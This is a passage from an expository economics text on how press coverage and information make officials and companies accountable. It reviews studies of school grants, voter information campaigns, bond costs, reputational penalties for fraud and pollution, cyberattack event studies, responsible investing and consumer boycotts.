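*The power of information* (2004) partly answers this by comparing schools at different distances from the nearest newspaper outlet. A reform that reached every school equally could not explain why those near an outlet gained more. Head teachers closer to an outlet knew more about the grant rules and the timing of payments, and their schools recovered more of their money. Enrolment also rose faster at schools near an outlet after the campaign began, although distance had made no difference to enrolment growth in earlier years.

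The comparison is stronger evidence that the campaign helped than of how much of the national improvement it caused. For a school whose head teacher knew nothing about the grant, the estimates imply an improvement of only 2 percentage points, which would mean that other reforms contributed little. But the margin of error is about 40 points in either direction, so other reforms could account for most of the improvement or almost none. Those reforms may also have reached schools near towns first, which tend to be closer to a newspaper outlet.

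Kuecken and Valfort reanalysed Reinikka and Svensson's study in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*. A later journal article, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirms that the campaign reduced the theft of grants. It also finds that enrolment rose, but this result is robust only with a better measure of enrolment that Reinikka and Svensson introduced in later work. The article does not support their conclusion that pupils learned more.

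### When information changes no votes

Overall, the largest set of experiments on informing voters found no evidence that typical non-partisan information campaigns change how people vote. Dunning and colleagues report the results in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019). The project, Metaketa I, planned seven randomised trials in six countries and had the teams agree in advance on how to combine the results. The teams gave voters information about politicians' performance shortly before an election, mostly through leaflets, videos or text messages.

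These findings are less vulnerable to selective publication than a collection of separate studies because the teams had committed to publishing a combined result whatever it was. Journals are more likely to publish a striking effect than a null one, so earlier studies may exaggerate how strongly voters react.

Voters' expectations explain part of the difference between studies. In Brazil, good and bad news had opposite effects, which roughly cancelled out in the average. But Dunning and colleagues also examined good and bad news separately and found no effect of either, so expectations cannot explain the whole difference.

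How people received the information probably matters more. A voter who gets a leaflet does not know whether the neighbours have seen it, and may not trust the sender. When a familiar local radio host discusses an audit, much of the town hears it at once, people talk about it, and the mayor's opponents can campaign on it. The Brazilian study measured the combined effect of all this, while most of the trials measured how a message affected the people who received it. The trials are therefore better evidence about leaflets than about the local press.

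Newspapers can also change how politicians behave without changing many votes. A representative who expects the local paper to report every missed opportunity may work harder so that voters have no reason to react. The Indian and American studies would detect this change, but an experiment run in the last weeks before an election would not.

### Bond investors as the audience

Local governments also answer to the investors who lend them money. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, studied municipal borrowing after local newspapers closed. Borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (0.05 to 0.11 percentage points), according to the summary in Nieman Reports. An increase of 10 basis points adds $650,000 to the cost of an average bond issue. Government salaries and deficits also rose.

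Newspapers often close in places with weakening economies, where lenders would demand higher interest anyway. Gao, Lee and Murphy tested for this and concluded that local economic decline did not explain the increase. Investors may instead expect officials to manage money worse when no reporter is watching, or they may charge more simply because they have less information. The higher salaries and deficits fit the first explanation, but both could be true. Researchers have since used newspaper closures to study violations by companies as well.

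Bond investors have a financial reason to react, whether or not they care about good government. But their reaction penalises the wrong people, because taxpayers bear the higher interest while the officials responsible may keep their jobs. Shareholders are in a similar position when a company pays a fine for something its managers did.

### A vote and a purchase

Customers can withdraw their money from a company much as voters withdraw support from a mayor, but the two penalties work differently.

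| | Vote | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Who has one | Adult citizens of the place the official governs | Anyone who can pay |
| How it counts | Equally, and the winner takes the whole office | In proportion to the money spent |
| When people use it | Together, on a fixed date every few years | Separately, at any time |
| What withdrawing it costs | Perhaps giving up a preferred party or policy | Giving up a product, or the expense of switching |
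| Whether the people harmed have one | Usually, if they are adults and live there | Only if they are customers |

A small number of votes can decide an election because the winner takes the whole office. A mayor with 51 percent of the vote in a two-candidate race is voted out if that share falls by two points, while a company that loses 2 percent of its customers loses about 2 percent of its sales and stays in business. A mayor with 70 percent can lose two points and stay in office, but the company still loses the sales. Customers should therefore penalize misconduct more often than voters do, but their penalties should rarely remove anyone unless a few large customers account for much of the revenue.

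Elections also solve a coordination problem, because everyone decides on the same day, after a campaign in which at least one candidate has a strong reason to repeat the story. A customer who reads about a company's misconduct may not need to buy anything from it for months, and may have forgotten by then. Competitors would gain from reminding people, but they have to be careful if they engage in the same misconduct, because buyers could punish the whole industry, as they did in the tuna boycott.

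The difficulty of switching also matters. Voters who dislike a corrupt mayor can often choose another candidate without giving up much, but customers who leave a company may have to pay more, accept a worse product or spend time switching. They should be least likely to leave when a product is much better than the alternatives or when they have built their work around it, even if they believe the story and disapprove.

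The Brazilian results suggest that a company's existing reputation should also affect how customers react to bad press. Customers who already think badly of a company learn little from one more story, so it may lose less than a trusted competitor would for the same conduct. This would weaken the incentive to improve for the companies that most need to.

Corrupt officials and misbehaving companies differ most in whether the people they harm can react. When a Brazilian mayor stole money meant for his town's clinics and roads, the residents could vote against him. Third parties harmed by a company have no purchases to withdraw, so coverage should help them less than it helps cheated customers. They may still have votes, which give politicians a reason to make a regulator act. But this takes longer, and people harmed in another country can't vote in the country that regulates the company.

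## How investors react

Shareholders who read about misconduct can sell within minutes, while voters have to wait for an election and customers have to find another supplier. Most shareholders who sell do so because they expect fines, lost customers or more expensive loans to reduce future profits, not because they want to punish anyone. Researchers have to work out how much of the fall in the share price comes from each of these expected losses.

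### Calculating a reputational penalty

The reputational penalty is what remains of the fall in a company's value after subtracting the costs that have nothing to do with reputation:

Reputational penalty = abnormal fall in value − fines and legal costs − correction of false accounts

Suppose the $10 billion company from the earlier event-study example, which had an abnormal loss of $500 million, had overstated its annual profit by $10 million. Investors had been paying $15 for every dollar of annual profit, so $150 million of the loss only corrects for the overstatement. Fines and settlements account for another $80 million. The remaining $270 million is the reputational penalty.

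That money represents expected damage to the business. At a discount rate of 8 percent, $270 million is the present value of losing about $22 million a year indefinitely. Lenders alone could cause most of that loss. If the company owes $2 billion and they raise its interest rate by one percentage point, it pays an extra $20 million a year.

Researchers cannot observe the reputational penalty directly, so their estimate of it includes any error in the other figures. On the day of the news, investors do not know that the legal costs will be $80 million. If they expected $200 million, the true reputational penalty was only $150 million. Researchers assume that such errors cancel out over many cases.

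Correcting for false accounts is harder. Investors who learn that profits were overstated may also conclude that the company is growing more slowly than they thought, and pay $14.80 for each dollar of profit instead of $15. That would remove another $130 million from the company's value. The formula would count this loss as lost reputation, although investors would be correcting another mistaken belief.

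### Accounting fraud

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, applied this method to American companies that had published false accounts. They collected all 585 cases that the SEC and the Department of Justice brought between 1978 and 2002. For each company, they added up the abnormal returns on each day with news of the case, from the first sign of trouble to the settlement. To estimate how much the false accounts had inflated a company's value, they multiplied its largest asset write-off after the fraud by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

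The 384 companies with enough data lost 38 percent of their value on average. The table sets their combined losses beside the worked example.

| | Worked example | 384 companies with false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal fall in value | $500 million | $152.5 billion |
| Fines and legal settlements | $80 million (16%) | $13.6 billion (9%) |
| Correction of false accounts | $150 million (30%) | $37.4 billion (25%) |
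| Reputational penalty | $270 million (54%) | $101.5 billion (67%) |

Companies lost about 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. Damage to its reputation accounted for $2.71 of that additional loss.

Investors reacted before the authorities disclosed their cases. Shares fell by 25 percent on average on the day of the first sign of trouble, and 98.5 percent of the abnormal returns that day were negative. Platinum Software lost 64 percent when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to restate its results. On the day the authorities first disclosed their case, the average fall was about 10 percent.

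These figures measure how much a company loses when its misconduct is revealed, which is not the same as the effect of press coverage. In more than half of the cases where Karpoff and colleagues could identify the first sign of trouble, it was the company's own disclosure of accounting irregularities. A newspaper that uncovers a fraud can presumably cause a similar loss, but Miller compared original stories with repeated ones and found that repeating a company's announcement adds little for investors.

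The ratio of 7.5 also reflects how light the legal penalties were. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies. If they had fined more companies, the ratio would have been lower even if customers and lenders had reacted the same way. A few very large cases also dominate the dollar totals, since the average loss was $397 million but the median was $21 million.

A more serious doubt is that managers may falsify accounts because the business is already failing. Of the companies studied, 34 percent filed for bankruptcy during the study, and some of the fall in their shares could reflect investors learning about the business's troubles rather than about the false accounts. But among the 194 companies that survived, lost reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73 percent. The conclusion also held when Karpoff and colleagues made large changes to the ratio they used to correct the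 accounts. The exact size of the penalty is uncertain, but errors like those in the worked example would have to be enormous to eliminate it.

The penalty was larger for companies that depend on implicit contracts, which are promises that a customer or supplier cannot easily enforce in court. For example, a software company's customers rely on it to keep fixing and updating the product for years. If its accounts were false, they have reason to doubt both that it is honest and that it will stay in business.

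### Pollution and other third-party harm

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that shares in companies that broke environmental laws also fell, but by about as much as the fines, damages and clean-up costs would explain. Companies with larger legal penalties suffered larger falls. Investors seem to have lowered their valuations to cover these expected costs, but little or nothing more for lost reputation.

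*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a research summary by the investment firm Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The researchers measured stock returns over two days around the first press report of each violation, but could document fines for only 148. The comparison between market losses and legal costs therefore rests on less evidence than the full sample suggests, and the violations with documented fines may not be typical.

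Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who is harmed, so a comparison within one system of regulation is more informative. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that Britain's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange imposed on listed companies. The Authority usually announced nothing until it had settled the penalty. Investors therefore learned about the misconduct and the fine at the same time, which leaves little need to guess what fine they had expected. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed only misconduct that had harmed customers or investors, not third parties.

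Trading partners' self-interest explains this pattern, even if none of them objects morally to the misconduct. For example, a supplier that delivers parts and waits 60 days for payment is more likely to go unpaid if the buyer's accounts were false, so it will ask for cash in advance or charge more. A bank will ask for a higher interest rate for the same reason. Together, these responses impose a heavy penalty on the company.

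If the same buyer poisons a river and can afford the fine, it will still pay the supplier on time, and the bank's loan will be about as safe as before. Neither the supplier nor the bank then has a selfish reason to change its terms.

This difference has a large effect in the cost condition. The example here keeps d at 0.2 and F at $100 million, as before, and assumes that the whole audience hears about the misconduct. If the audience's penalty L is 7.5 times F, as in the fraud cases, the expected cost of misconduct is 0.2 × ($100m + $750m) = $170 million. If L is close to zero, as it was for pollution, the expected cost is about $20 million, which is the expected fine alone. Coverage of pollution can still raise that figure by making discovery more likely or by pushing a regulator to impose a larger fine.

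Harm to customers and harm to others are not always easy to separate. A careful customer could take a company's pollution violations as a warning that it may also ignore quality controls. Customers may also object to the pollution itself. The environmental results suggest that investors in the 1980s and 1990s did not expect either reaction to cost companies much.

### What the report says about responsibility

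Two cases involving carmakers do not easily fit the pattern. General Motors' shares fell only 1.8 percent in a week in 2014 after news about faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths. Volkswagen's shares collapsed in September 2015, when American regulators announced that the company had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. The switches endangered General Motors' own customers, while much of the harm from Volkswagen's extra pollution fell on people who had never bought its cars.

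Part of the explanation is that Volkswagen had also deceived its customers and might have to repair the more than 11 million vehicles that turned out to contain the software. General Motors had been recalling cars since February 2014, so investors already knew some of the bad news. But Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior*, use the contrast to raise another possibility, that investors respond to what they learn from the first news reports about the company's responsibility.

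The researchers searched newspaper databases for misconduct by listed companies in Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium between 1995 and 2005. The cases ranged from accounting fraud and bribery to price fixing, discrimination and pollution. They excluded cases with missing data and those where the company had made another announcement on the same day, which left 345. They then read the articles that 20 leading newspapers published on the day each story broke, and recorded the amount and content of the coverage.

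Over the five trading days around the first report, shares fell an average of 1.41 percent more than expected. That is €141 million for a company worth €10 billion. The number of words newspapers printed made no measurable difference.

The fall in share prices varied with the content of the articles. With other factors held constant, it was about 3 percentage points larger when the misconduct had happened in the company's home country, where most shareholders probably lived and could judge the misconduct by familiar laws. It was also about 3 points larger when the articles gave any figure for the consequences, such as the size of a bribe or a possible fine. When the articles reported that an authority had opened a formal investigation, the fall was about 5 points larger than when the story first appeared at the end of a case. Official confirmation cannot fully explain the larger falls, because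 rumours also produced one in the most complete version of the analysis, though not in the others.

Blaming the company itself rather than named executives or employees also made share prices fall further. Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018) explain in *How the media influence investors’ reactions to corporate misconduct*, a summary for general readers, that a company can dismiss a few dishonest employees, while a problem with its culture or procedures is likely to continue. In that case, investors have more reason to expect customers and lenders to protect themselves.

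This effect was smaller at companies with more independent boards. The estimates imply that blaming the company added about 12 percentage points to the fall when a fifth of the directors were independent of management, and about 7 when two fifths were. Above roughly that second level, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Investors may have trusted independent directors to fix the problem. These estimates are very large compared with the average fall of 1.41 percent, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

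Carberry and colleagues found no connection between the amount of coverage and the size of the fall in share price. This is surprising because worse misconduct usually gets more space, so researchers would expect more coverage to go with larger price falls even if the coverage itself had no effect. But the study counted only first-day articles in the largest newspapers, so it could have missed the effect on investors of a scandal that grows over several weeks. Stäbler and Fischer, by contrast, found that American share prices reacted only when at least four major outlets covered an incident.

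A likely reason for the result is that investors need to hear news only once. Professional traders follow the news all day, and a single credible article in the Financial Times can change a share price before most people have seen it. In the cost condition, c is close to 1 for investors after the first credible report, so further articles can affect only L, by making the company's responsibility clearer. Customers follow business news less closely, so the amount of coverage could matter a great deal to them.

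### How certain are the averages? The case of cyberattacks

When shares fall by 25 percent and almost every company in the sample is affected, the reaction is clear without sophisticated statistics. An average fall of about 1 percent is much harder to separate from ordinary price movements. Research on cyberattacks shows how much the estimated effect can depend on the method.

A hacked company is partly a victim, but it may also have broken a law or a promise by failing to protect its customers' data. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, examined 776 attacks on listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. They found that companies lost an average of $309 million in value on the day of the first report and $619 million over three days. Losses were larger for severe attacks, for a company's first attack, and for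 attacks reported by influential outlets such as CNN or the Financial Times. The last result may reflect editors' choices more than their influence on investors, because major outlets are more likely to cover the most damaging attacks.

Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, studied the same years and reached a different conclusion. They narrowed more than 100,000 news headlines about cybercrime to incidents at 119 North American companies. Over the three days around the news, shares fell by an average of 0.89 percent, in line with earlier research. Under the usual statistical test, the chance of such a result if attacks had no effect was well below 1 percent. After they corrected the test for two common errors, the average fall was no longer statistically significant.

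Both errors concern the standard error, which measures how far an average could be off by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant when the average is at least about twice its standard error.

News of misconduct makes share prices move more than usual, in both directions. Some companies' shares fall sharply because the news is worse than expected, while others rise because it is milder than the rumours. Researchers often judge these movements against a share's normal volatility over earlier months, which makes their estimate of the average reaction look more precise than it is.

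The other error is to treat each incident as a separate piece of evidence. Hackers often attack similar companies, whose shares tend to move together, and one attack can also affect the shares of competitors. If two companies fall for the same reason, the second fall provides less new information than the first. With N incidents, volatility s and an average correlation r between the abnormal returns, the standard error of the average is

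Standard error = (s ÷ √N) × √(1 + (N − 1) × r)

The second part equals 1 and has no effect when r is zero, but even a tiny correlation makes it matter when N is large. The table uses invented figures for 400 incidents with an average fall of 0.89 percent.

| Assumptions | Standard error | Average fall divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of 2% from calm months, no correlation | 0.10 points | 8.9 |
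| Volatility of 4% on days with news, no correlation | 0.20 points | 4.5 |
| Volatility of 4% and an average correlation of 0.02 | 0.60 points | 1.5 |

The average fall is the same in every row, but in the last row it could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.02 is too small to notice between any two companies, but it means that 400 incidents provide only as much information as about 45 independent ones.

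The correction can also be too strict if the incidents are spread out over time. Shares in different companies move together mainly when measured on the same days, so attacks years apart should provide nearly independent evidence. The loss may also be real even though the result is not significant. An average fall of 0.89 percent remains the best single estimate from this sample, but the data are too noisy to rule out zero.

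Even after the correction, Celeny and colleagues estimate that shares fell by 1.3 percent on average after data breaches and by 5.2 percent after attacks on healthcare companies. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, had no clear effect. This fits the pattern for counterparty harm, because data breaches expose customers while ransomware mostly hurts the company. However, the researchers tested many types of attack, industries, years and news sources, and testing so many categories usually produces a few significant results by chance.

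Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues reach the same conclusions in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of the research that has not been peer reviewed. They also cite evidence that an attack on one company affects trading in its competitors' shares, which is a reason to expect the correlation that the usual test ignores.

Average dollar losses are also hard to interpret because they depend on company size. The 1.3 percent fall after data breaches was worth $1.9 billion on average, while the 5.2 percent fall in healthcare was worth $1.2 billion because the healthcare companies were smaller. Similarly, an average loss of $309 million can mean that most companies lost a moderate amount or that a few very large ones lost a lot.

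The same doubts apply to the average fall of 1.41 percent that Carberry and colleagues found. Their test measured volatility in the months before the news and assumed that companies' returns were independent, and the cyberattack research corrected for both. Their comparisons between kinds of report use another method, so this problem affects them less. It also matters much less for the fraud results, because a fall of 25 percent would remain statistically significant even if its standard error were many times larger.

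### Investors who act on principle

Some investors object to misconduct even when it does not threaten their returns. They could matter most when misconduct harms third parties, because suppliers and lenders then have little selfish reason to react. Such investors can sell their shares (divestment) or keep them and press managers to change (engagement). Robert Monks's campaign at Sears and the CalPERS letters were early examples of engagement, though both were about poor returns rather than harm to third parties.

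Divestment puts less pressure on a company than its supporters often assume. When some investors sell their shares over misconduct, others who do not care about it will buy them at a small discount. The company neither pays nor receives anything when investors trade its existing shares, so it loses money only if it has to issue new ones. If it plans to raise $500 million and divestment has lowered its share price by 2 percent, it loses about $10 million, which will not persuade it to spend $100 million on cleaner equipment. The pressure is greater on companies that have to raise money repeatedly, as AI developers do, and on managers who receive much of their pay in shares.

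*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) uses a theoretical model to compare divestment with engagement. In the model, engagement produces the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about harm to others and can vote on the company's conduct. Divestment does so only if everyone cares a great deal. Suppose cleaner equipment would cost a company $100 million and spare its neighbours $150 million of harm. A shareholder who owns one hundred-thousandth of the company would bear $1,000 of the cost. They should vote for the equipment if they would give up $1,000 to prevent $150 million of harm, which requires only slight concern for others.

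The model's conclusion reverses if most shareholders are purely selfish. They would vote against the equipment, so selling shares becomes more effective than engagement, although it still falls short of the best result. The argument for engagement also depends on shareholders being able to vote on such decisions. Many people own shares through funds whose managers vote for them, and companies rarely put a choice of equipment to a vote.

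Evidence on what these investors achieve is mixed. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg (2023) found that funds which promise to invest responsibly choose companies that already pollute less and have safer workplaces. But the companies' conduct did not improve measurably when these funds invested more in them, and the funds made little use of shareholder proposals.

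Selling a polluter's shares may even make its pollution worse. Hartzmark and Shue studied how companies' environmental impact changes with the cost of raising money in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023). When raising money became more expensive for heavy polluters, their impact got considerably worse, while cheaper financing led to small improvements at most among companies that were already clean. A polluter that struggles to raise money has less to spend on replacing old equipment.

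Research has found more effect when investors react to a particular incident. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), in *Does Money Talk?*, found that after negative environmental and social incidents became public, investors who cared about these issues tended to sell, and companies exposed to such selling later improved their environmental and social policies. This could be consistent with the research on responsible funds, because a fund that quietly holds shares for years gives managers little reason to change, but managers may fear a wave of selling just after a scandal, when other investors are also nervous. If so, press coverage helps by prompting many investors to act at once, much as an election does for voters.

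Companies with many such shareholders might have improved anyway, for example because they operate in countries with stricter rules. Improved policies are also weaker evidence than improved conduct, since a company can publish a human rights policy within weeks and keep buying from the same factory. Engagement is even harder to evaluate, because most of it takes place in private meetings and investors have more reason to publicise the ones that succeeded.

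## How customers react

Investors who sell after a scandal are often guessing that customers will leave. Researchers can check that guess against sales records and mobile phone location data. Most shoppers change their habits less than they say they would, and the changes last weeks rather than years.

### What people say and what they buy

It is easy to tell a survey researcher that you avoid companies that pollute or mistreat workers. In a shop, the same person also cares about price, taste and habit. They may never have heard of the incident either, since few people could keep track of every one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money* (2023), a research summary on a Columbia Law School site, reports that thousands come to light every year.

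One study combined weekly sales from about 50,000 American shops with reports of misconduct collected by RepRisk, a company that searches more than 100,000 public sources for bad news about firms. It found no consistent change in sales across all the incidents, but after 76 highly visible ones, the brand's weekly sales fell by 5.8 percent for four weeks, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Most of this drop seems to have come from falling demand rather than from product recalls that emptied the shelves.

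A brand that sells $1 billion a year would lose about $4.5 million in sales from a fall of that size, less than half a percent of its annual total. The lost profit would be smaller, since the company saves the cost of the goods it did not sell. Shoppers like these would add very little to L in the cost condition. The most visible incidents were probably also among the worst, so the contrast with the full sample does not prove that coverage alone made the difference.

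Duan, Li and Michaely, in *Consumers Reactions to Corporate ESG Performance*, counted shop visits instead of sales, using anonymised location data from phone apps matched to the shops of listed American companies. A company with one reported environmental, social or governance (ESG) incident in a month had about 1.2 percent fewer visits the following month than companies with none. Li (2024), presenting the research, reported a stronger effect in Democratic counties with more educated and younger residents.

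Dube, Lee and Wang, in *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?*, found no significant change in customer visits on average. Visits fell modestly in the counties where people cared most about ESG issues, then recovered within six weeks, while visits rose where people cared least. For example, if 40 percent of a chain's visits came from the first kind of county and fell by 3 percent, while the other 60 percent rose by 2 percent, the total would not change.

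Customers do not always agree on what counts as bad news, which may explain why visits can rise after it. Wang gives the example of Budweiser in Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. The beer brand retreated from a marketing partnership with a transgender influencer after conservatives boycotted it, although other customers had approved of the partnership. Few people would defend poisoned water or forced labour, so an average across all kinds of incident may hide a stronger reaction to the clearest wrongs.

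Both teams found small effects, though they disagree about the average. A true average of around 1 percent could easily be missed in one sample and detected in another.

The amount of coverage seems to matter to customers, though it didn't to the European investors studied by Carberry and colleagues. In an earlier version of their paper (2023), Dube and colleagues found that customers reacted more negatively where more local newspapers were available and when national or global outlets covered the news. *Do Consumers Care About ESG* (2026) found similar evidence in supermarket barcode data. Companies with better environmental and social ratings sold more, and a falling rating hurt sales more when press coverage was also negative. These reactions were stronger in richer and more Democratic counties, and environmental disasters made people living nearby more sensitive to the ratings.

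Customers' reactions may also depend on their age. Houston, Lin, Shan and Shen examined almost 150 million purchases by American households between 2008 and 2019 and found that younger buyers in particular cared about such scandals, according to Chicago Booth.

### The Goya boycott

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin American food brand in the United States, praised President Donald Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. The case is a good test of whether intense publicity changes what people buy, although the remark was not misconduct.

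In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) tracked the purchases of individual consumers. They report that the boycott dominated both social media and press coverage. But sales rose by 22 percent for a short time, according to *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

Most of the change in Goya's sales came from people who had not been regular customers. Liaukonytė and colleagues found that sales rose by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties, with no strong decline in heavily Democratic ones. Latino consumers, who are Goya's core customers and tend to lean Democratic, did not significantly reduce their purchases. The overall increase disappeared within three weeks. According to SciTechDaily, first-time buyers from Republican areas did not keep buying the brand,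 and a modest boycott effect in Democratic counties lasted up to eight weeks.

A boycott can reduce sales only if the people who object were already buying the product. Many of Trump's opponents had presumably never bought Goya beans, while any of his supporters could join the buycott for a couple of dollars. Regular customers who joined the boycott would have had to change what they cooked or find another brand that tasted right.

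Tuchman offers a less political explanation for part of the increase. She told Bomgardner, in *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?*, that the publicity may have worked like advertising, with some people buying Goya because they had heard the name so often. She also thinks managers can feel fairly calm, since growing evidence suggests that even a big scandal does not affect sales for long. That reassurance applies better to political disputes than to misconduct, because a company that has cheated its customers is unlikely to attract many new ones who want to reward it.

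### What decides whether customers leave

A customer who knows about the misconduct has a reason to leave when

H + M + V > Q + S

H is the harm the customer expects from staying, M is what they would pay to avoid supporting the company, and V is the embarrassment of being seen with its product. On the other side, Q is what they lose by using the best alternative, and S is the cost of switching.

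An angrier customer may still be less likely to leave a company if switching is harder. A shopper who would pay 50 cents extra to avoid a brand of beans will switch if a similar tin on the same shelf costs 20 cents more. A bank customer might be willing to pay $50 to change banks, but will stay if moving the account and its regular payments would take a day that they value at $150.

A company sells less when its customers have close substitutes. The supermarket research suggests that shoppers compare companies, because a firm sold less when its rivals had better environmental and social ratings. But Dube and colleagues found that loyalty softened customers' reaction to bad news. Some loyal customers may forgive the company, while others just find it inconvenient to leave.

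Misconduct that harms customers should affect their behavior more than misconduct that harms other people, for the same reason that counterparty harm costs companies more in the stock market. Data breaches complicate this. Customers whose details a hacker has stolen have suffered directly, and the company often has to tell them, so they may learn of the breach without any press coverage. But leaving may bring them little benefit, because closing the account does not bring the data back and most people cannot judge whether a competitor protects its records any better.

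The fall in share prices that Celeny and colleagues found after data breaches could therefore reflect few lost customers, since it also reflects the cost of repairs, notifications and lawsuits. Customers who lose trust may also keep their accounts but stop storing their card details or use the service less, which a company that counts only closed accounts would miss.

Visible products expose their owners to other people's opinions. Neighbours can see a car in the drive, but few know which company insures it. This should make V larger for cars, clothes and phones than for insurance, electricity or business software, although the effect of visibility is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between these products.

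Coverage affects whether customers know about the misconduct and whether they still remember it when they next buy. The sales declines of four to six weeks suggest that shoppers return once a story leaves the news. A single story may cause a short dip in grocery sales, but only repeated coverage or a lasting change in the brand's image is likely to affect a purchase people make every eight years, such as a car.

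### Volkswagen and collective reputation

Customers sometimes also punish companies that had no part in the misconduct. In September 2015, American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 percent, and that buyers valued these companies' vehicles $2,057 less on average.

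The researchers combined a before-and-after comparison with a model of demand, which infers how much people value different cars from the choices they make. The $2,057 is roughly the discount that would have made the average car as attractive as before, or only about 4 percent of the price of a $50,000 car. Buyers must switch very readily between similar cars if so small a change reduced sales by a third. The size of the loss is less certain than its direction, because nobody can observe what the other German companies would have sold without the scandal.

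A scandal can also help rivals, because customers who leave Volkswagen may buy from them instead. But the other German carmakers apparently lost more from the damage to their shared image than they gained this way. Companies from one country often profit from a common reputation, in this case for engineering. Chambers of commerce even advertise it for them, as INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, notes. Buyers who cannot inspect a car's software judge each maker by the group's reputation, which can be reasonable after bad news as well as good.

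When customers judge companies by one another's conduct, the companies share what economists call a collective reputation, which changes what each gains by behaving well. For example, each of two carmakers might have a 20 percent chance of a scandal unless it spends $25 million on prevention. A scandal at either would cost $200 million in lost profit.

| | Customers blame only the guilty company | Customers blame both equally |
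|---|---|---|
| Loss to the guilty company | $200 million | $100 million |
| Loss to the other company | Nothing | $100 million |
| What prevention saves the company that pays for it | 0.2 × $200m = $40 million | 0.2 × $100m = $20 million |
| Is $25 million on prevention worthwhile for that company? | Yes | No |

When customers blame both companies for a scandal at either one, neither will pay for prevention on its own, because it would cost a company $25 million and save each of them only $20 million. A company that paid would still expect to lose $20 million from its careless rival's scandals, so each would like to make the other behave, for example through an industry code with inspections.

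Policing a rival is awkward, however, because exposing its misconduct causes the loss that both companies want to avoid. A company may prefer to complain privately or say nothing, which could help explain why competitors revealed so few of the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied. The example also leaves out fines and repairs, which Volkswagen had to pay for alone, so it had more reason to avoid the scandal than the table suggests.

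### Boycotts that work through publicity

The typical boycott has little effect on a company's sales, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. But when Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, he found that about 25 percent of the targeted firms had conceded to the activists' demands, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of his work.

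King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argues that a boycott threatens a company's reputation as well as its revenue, largely through the media. According to a bibliography entry on the paper, companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation or sales were already declining.

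King took his cases from newspapers, so his sample leaves out boycotts that no reporter covered. The success rate for all boycotts is therefore probably below a quarter. Public anger may also explain some of the effect attributed to coverage. A boycott with wide support attracts more reporters and frightens managers more, so it might have succeeded with less press.

The finding about declining reputations seems to conflict with the evidence from Brazilian elections, which suggested that a company with a bad reputation has less to lose from another bad story. The difference may be that King measured recent declines. A company whose reputation has just fallen may still have more to lose, so its managers have reason to worry, while managers of a company that people have disliked for decades may have stopped worrying.

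King's later article, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), distinguishes two ways of putting pressure on a company. Market disruption interferes with its ability to earn or raise money, which he measures by the fall in its share price. Mediated disruption damages its image through media coverage, which he measures by the number of national news reports. Boycotts backed by a formal organisation, a public demonstration or a celebrity received more coverage, but this backing did not make share prices fall further.

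Large companies targeted by boycotts were more vulnerable to share-price falls and to press coverage, while companies with spare resources suffered smaller share-price falls. A high reputation ranking protected a company's share price at first but attracted more coverage, and continued coverage was associated with further falls.

In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth, which Jackson said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement shortly after the boycott began and announced that it would increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35 percent. People buy cars so rarely that Toyota is unlikely to have waited to see what happened to sales. Dropping an advertisement is inexpensive, and managers will more readily make a small concession to end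 bad publicity than abandon a profitable line of business.

A boycott can also hurt a company by weakening its political support, even if every shopper keeps buying. McDonnell and Werner found that after a boycott, politicians returned a larger share of the company's campaign contributions, Congress invited its representatives to testify less often, and the government awarded it fewer contracts. Politicians who accept money from a company in the news risk sharing its bad publicity, which they can avoid by returning the contribution.

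Boycotts may become less effective as more groups use them. King told the Northwestern institute that, with activists on both sides of politics now targeting companies, a firm might do better to "wait it out", because a boycott that makes the news one day may be gone the next. If managers agree, campaigners will need to keep a story in the news longer to win the same concession.

### Business customers

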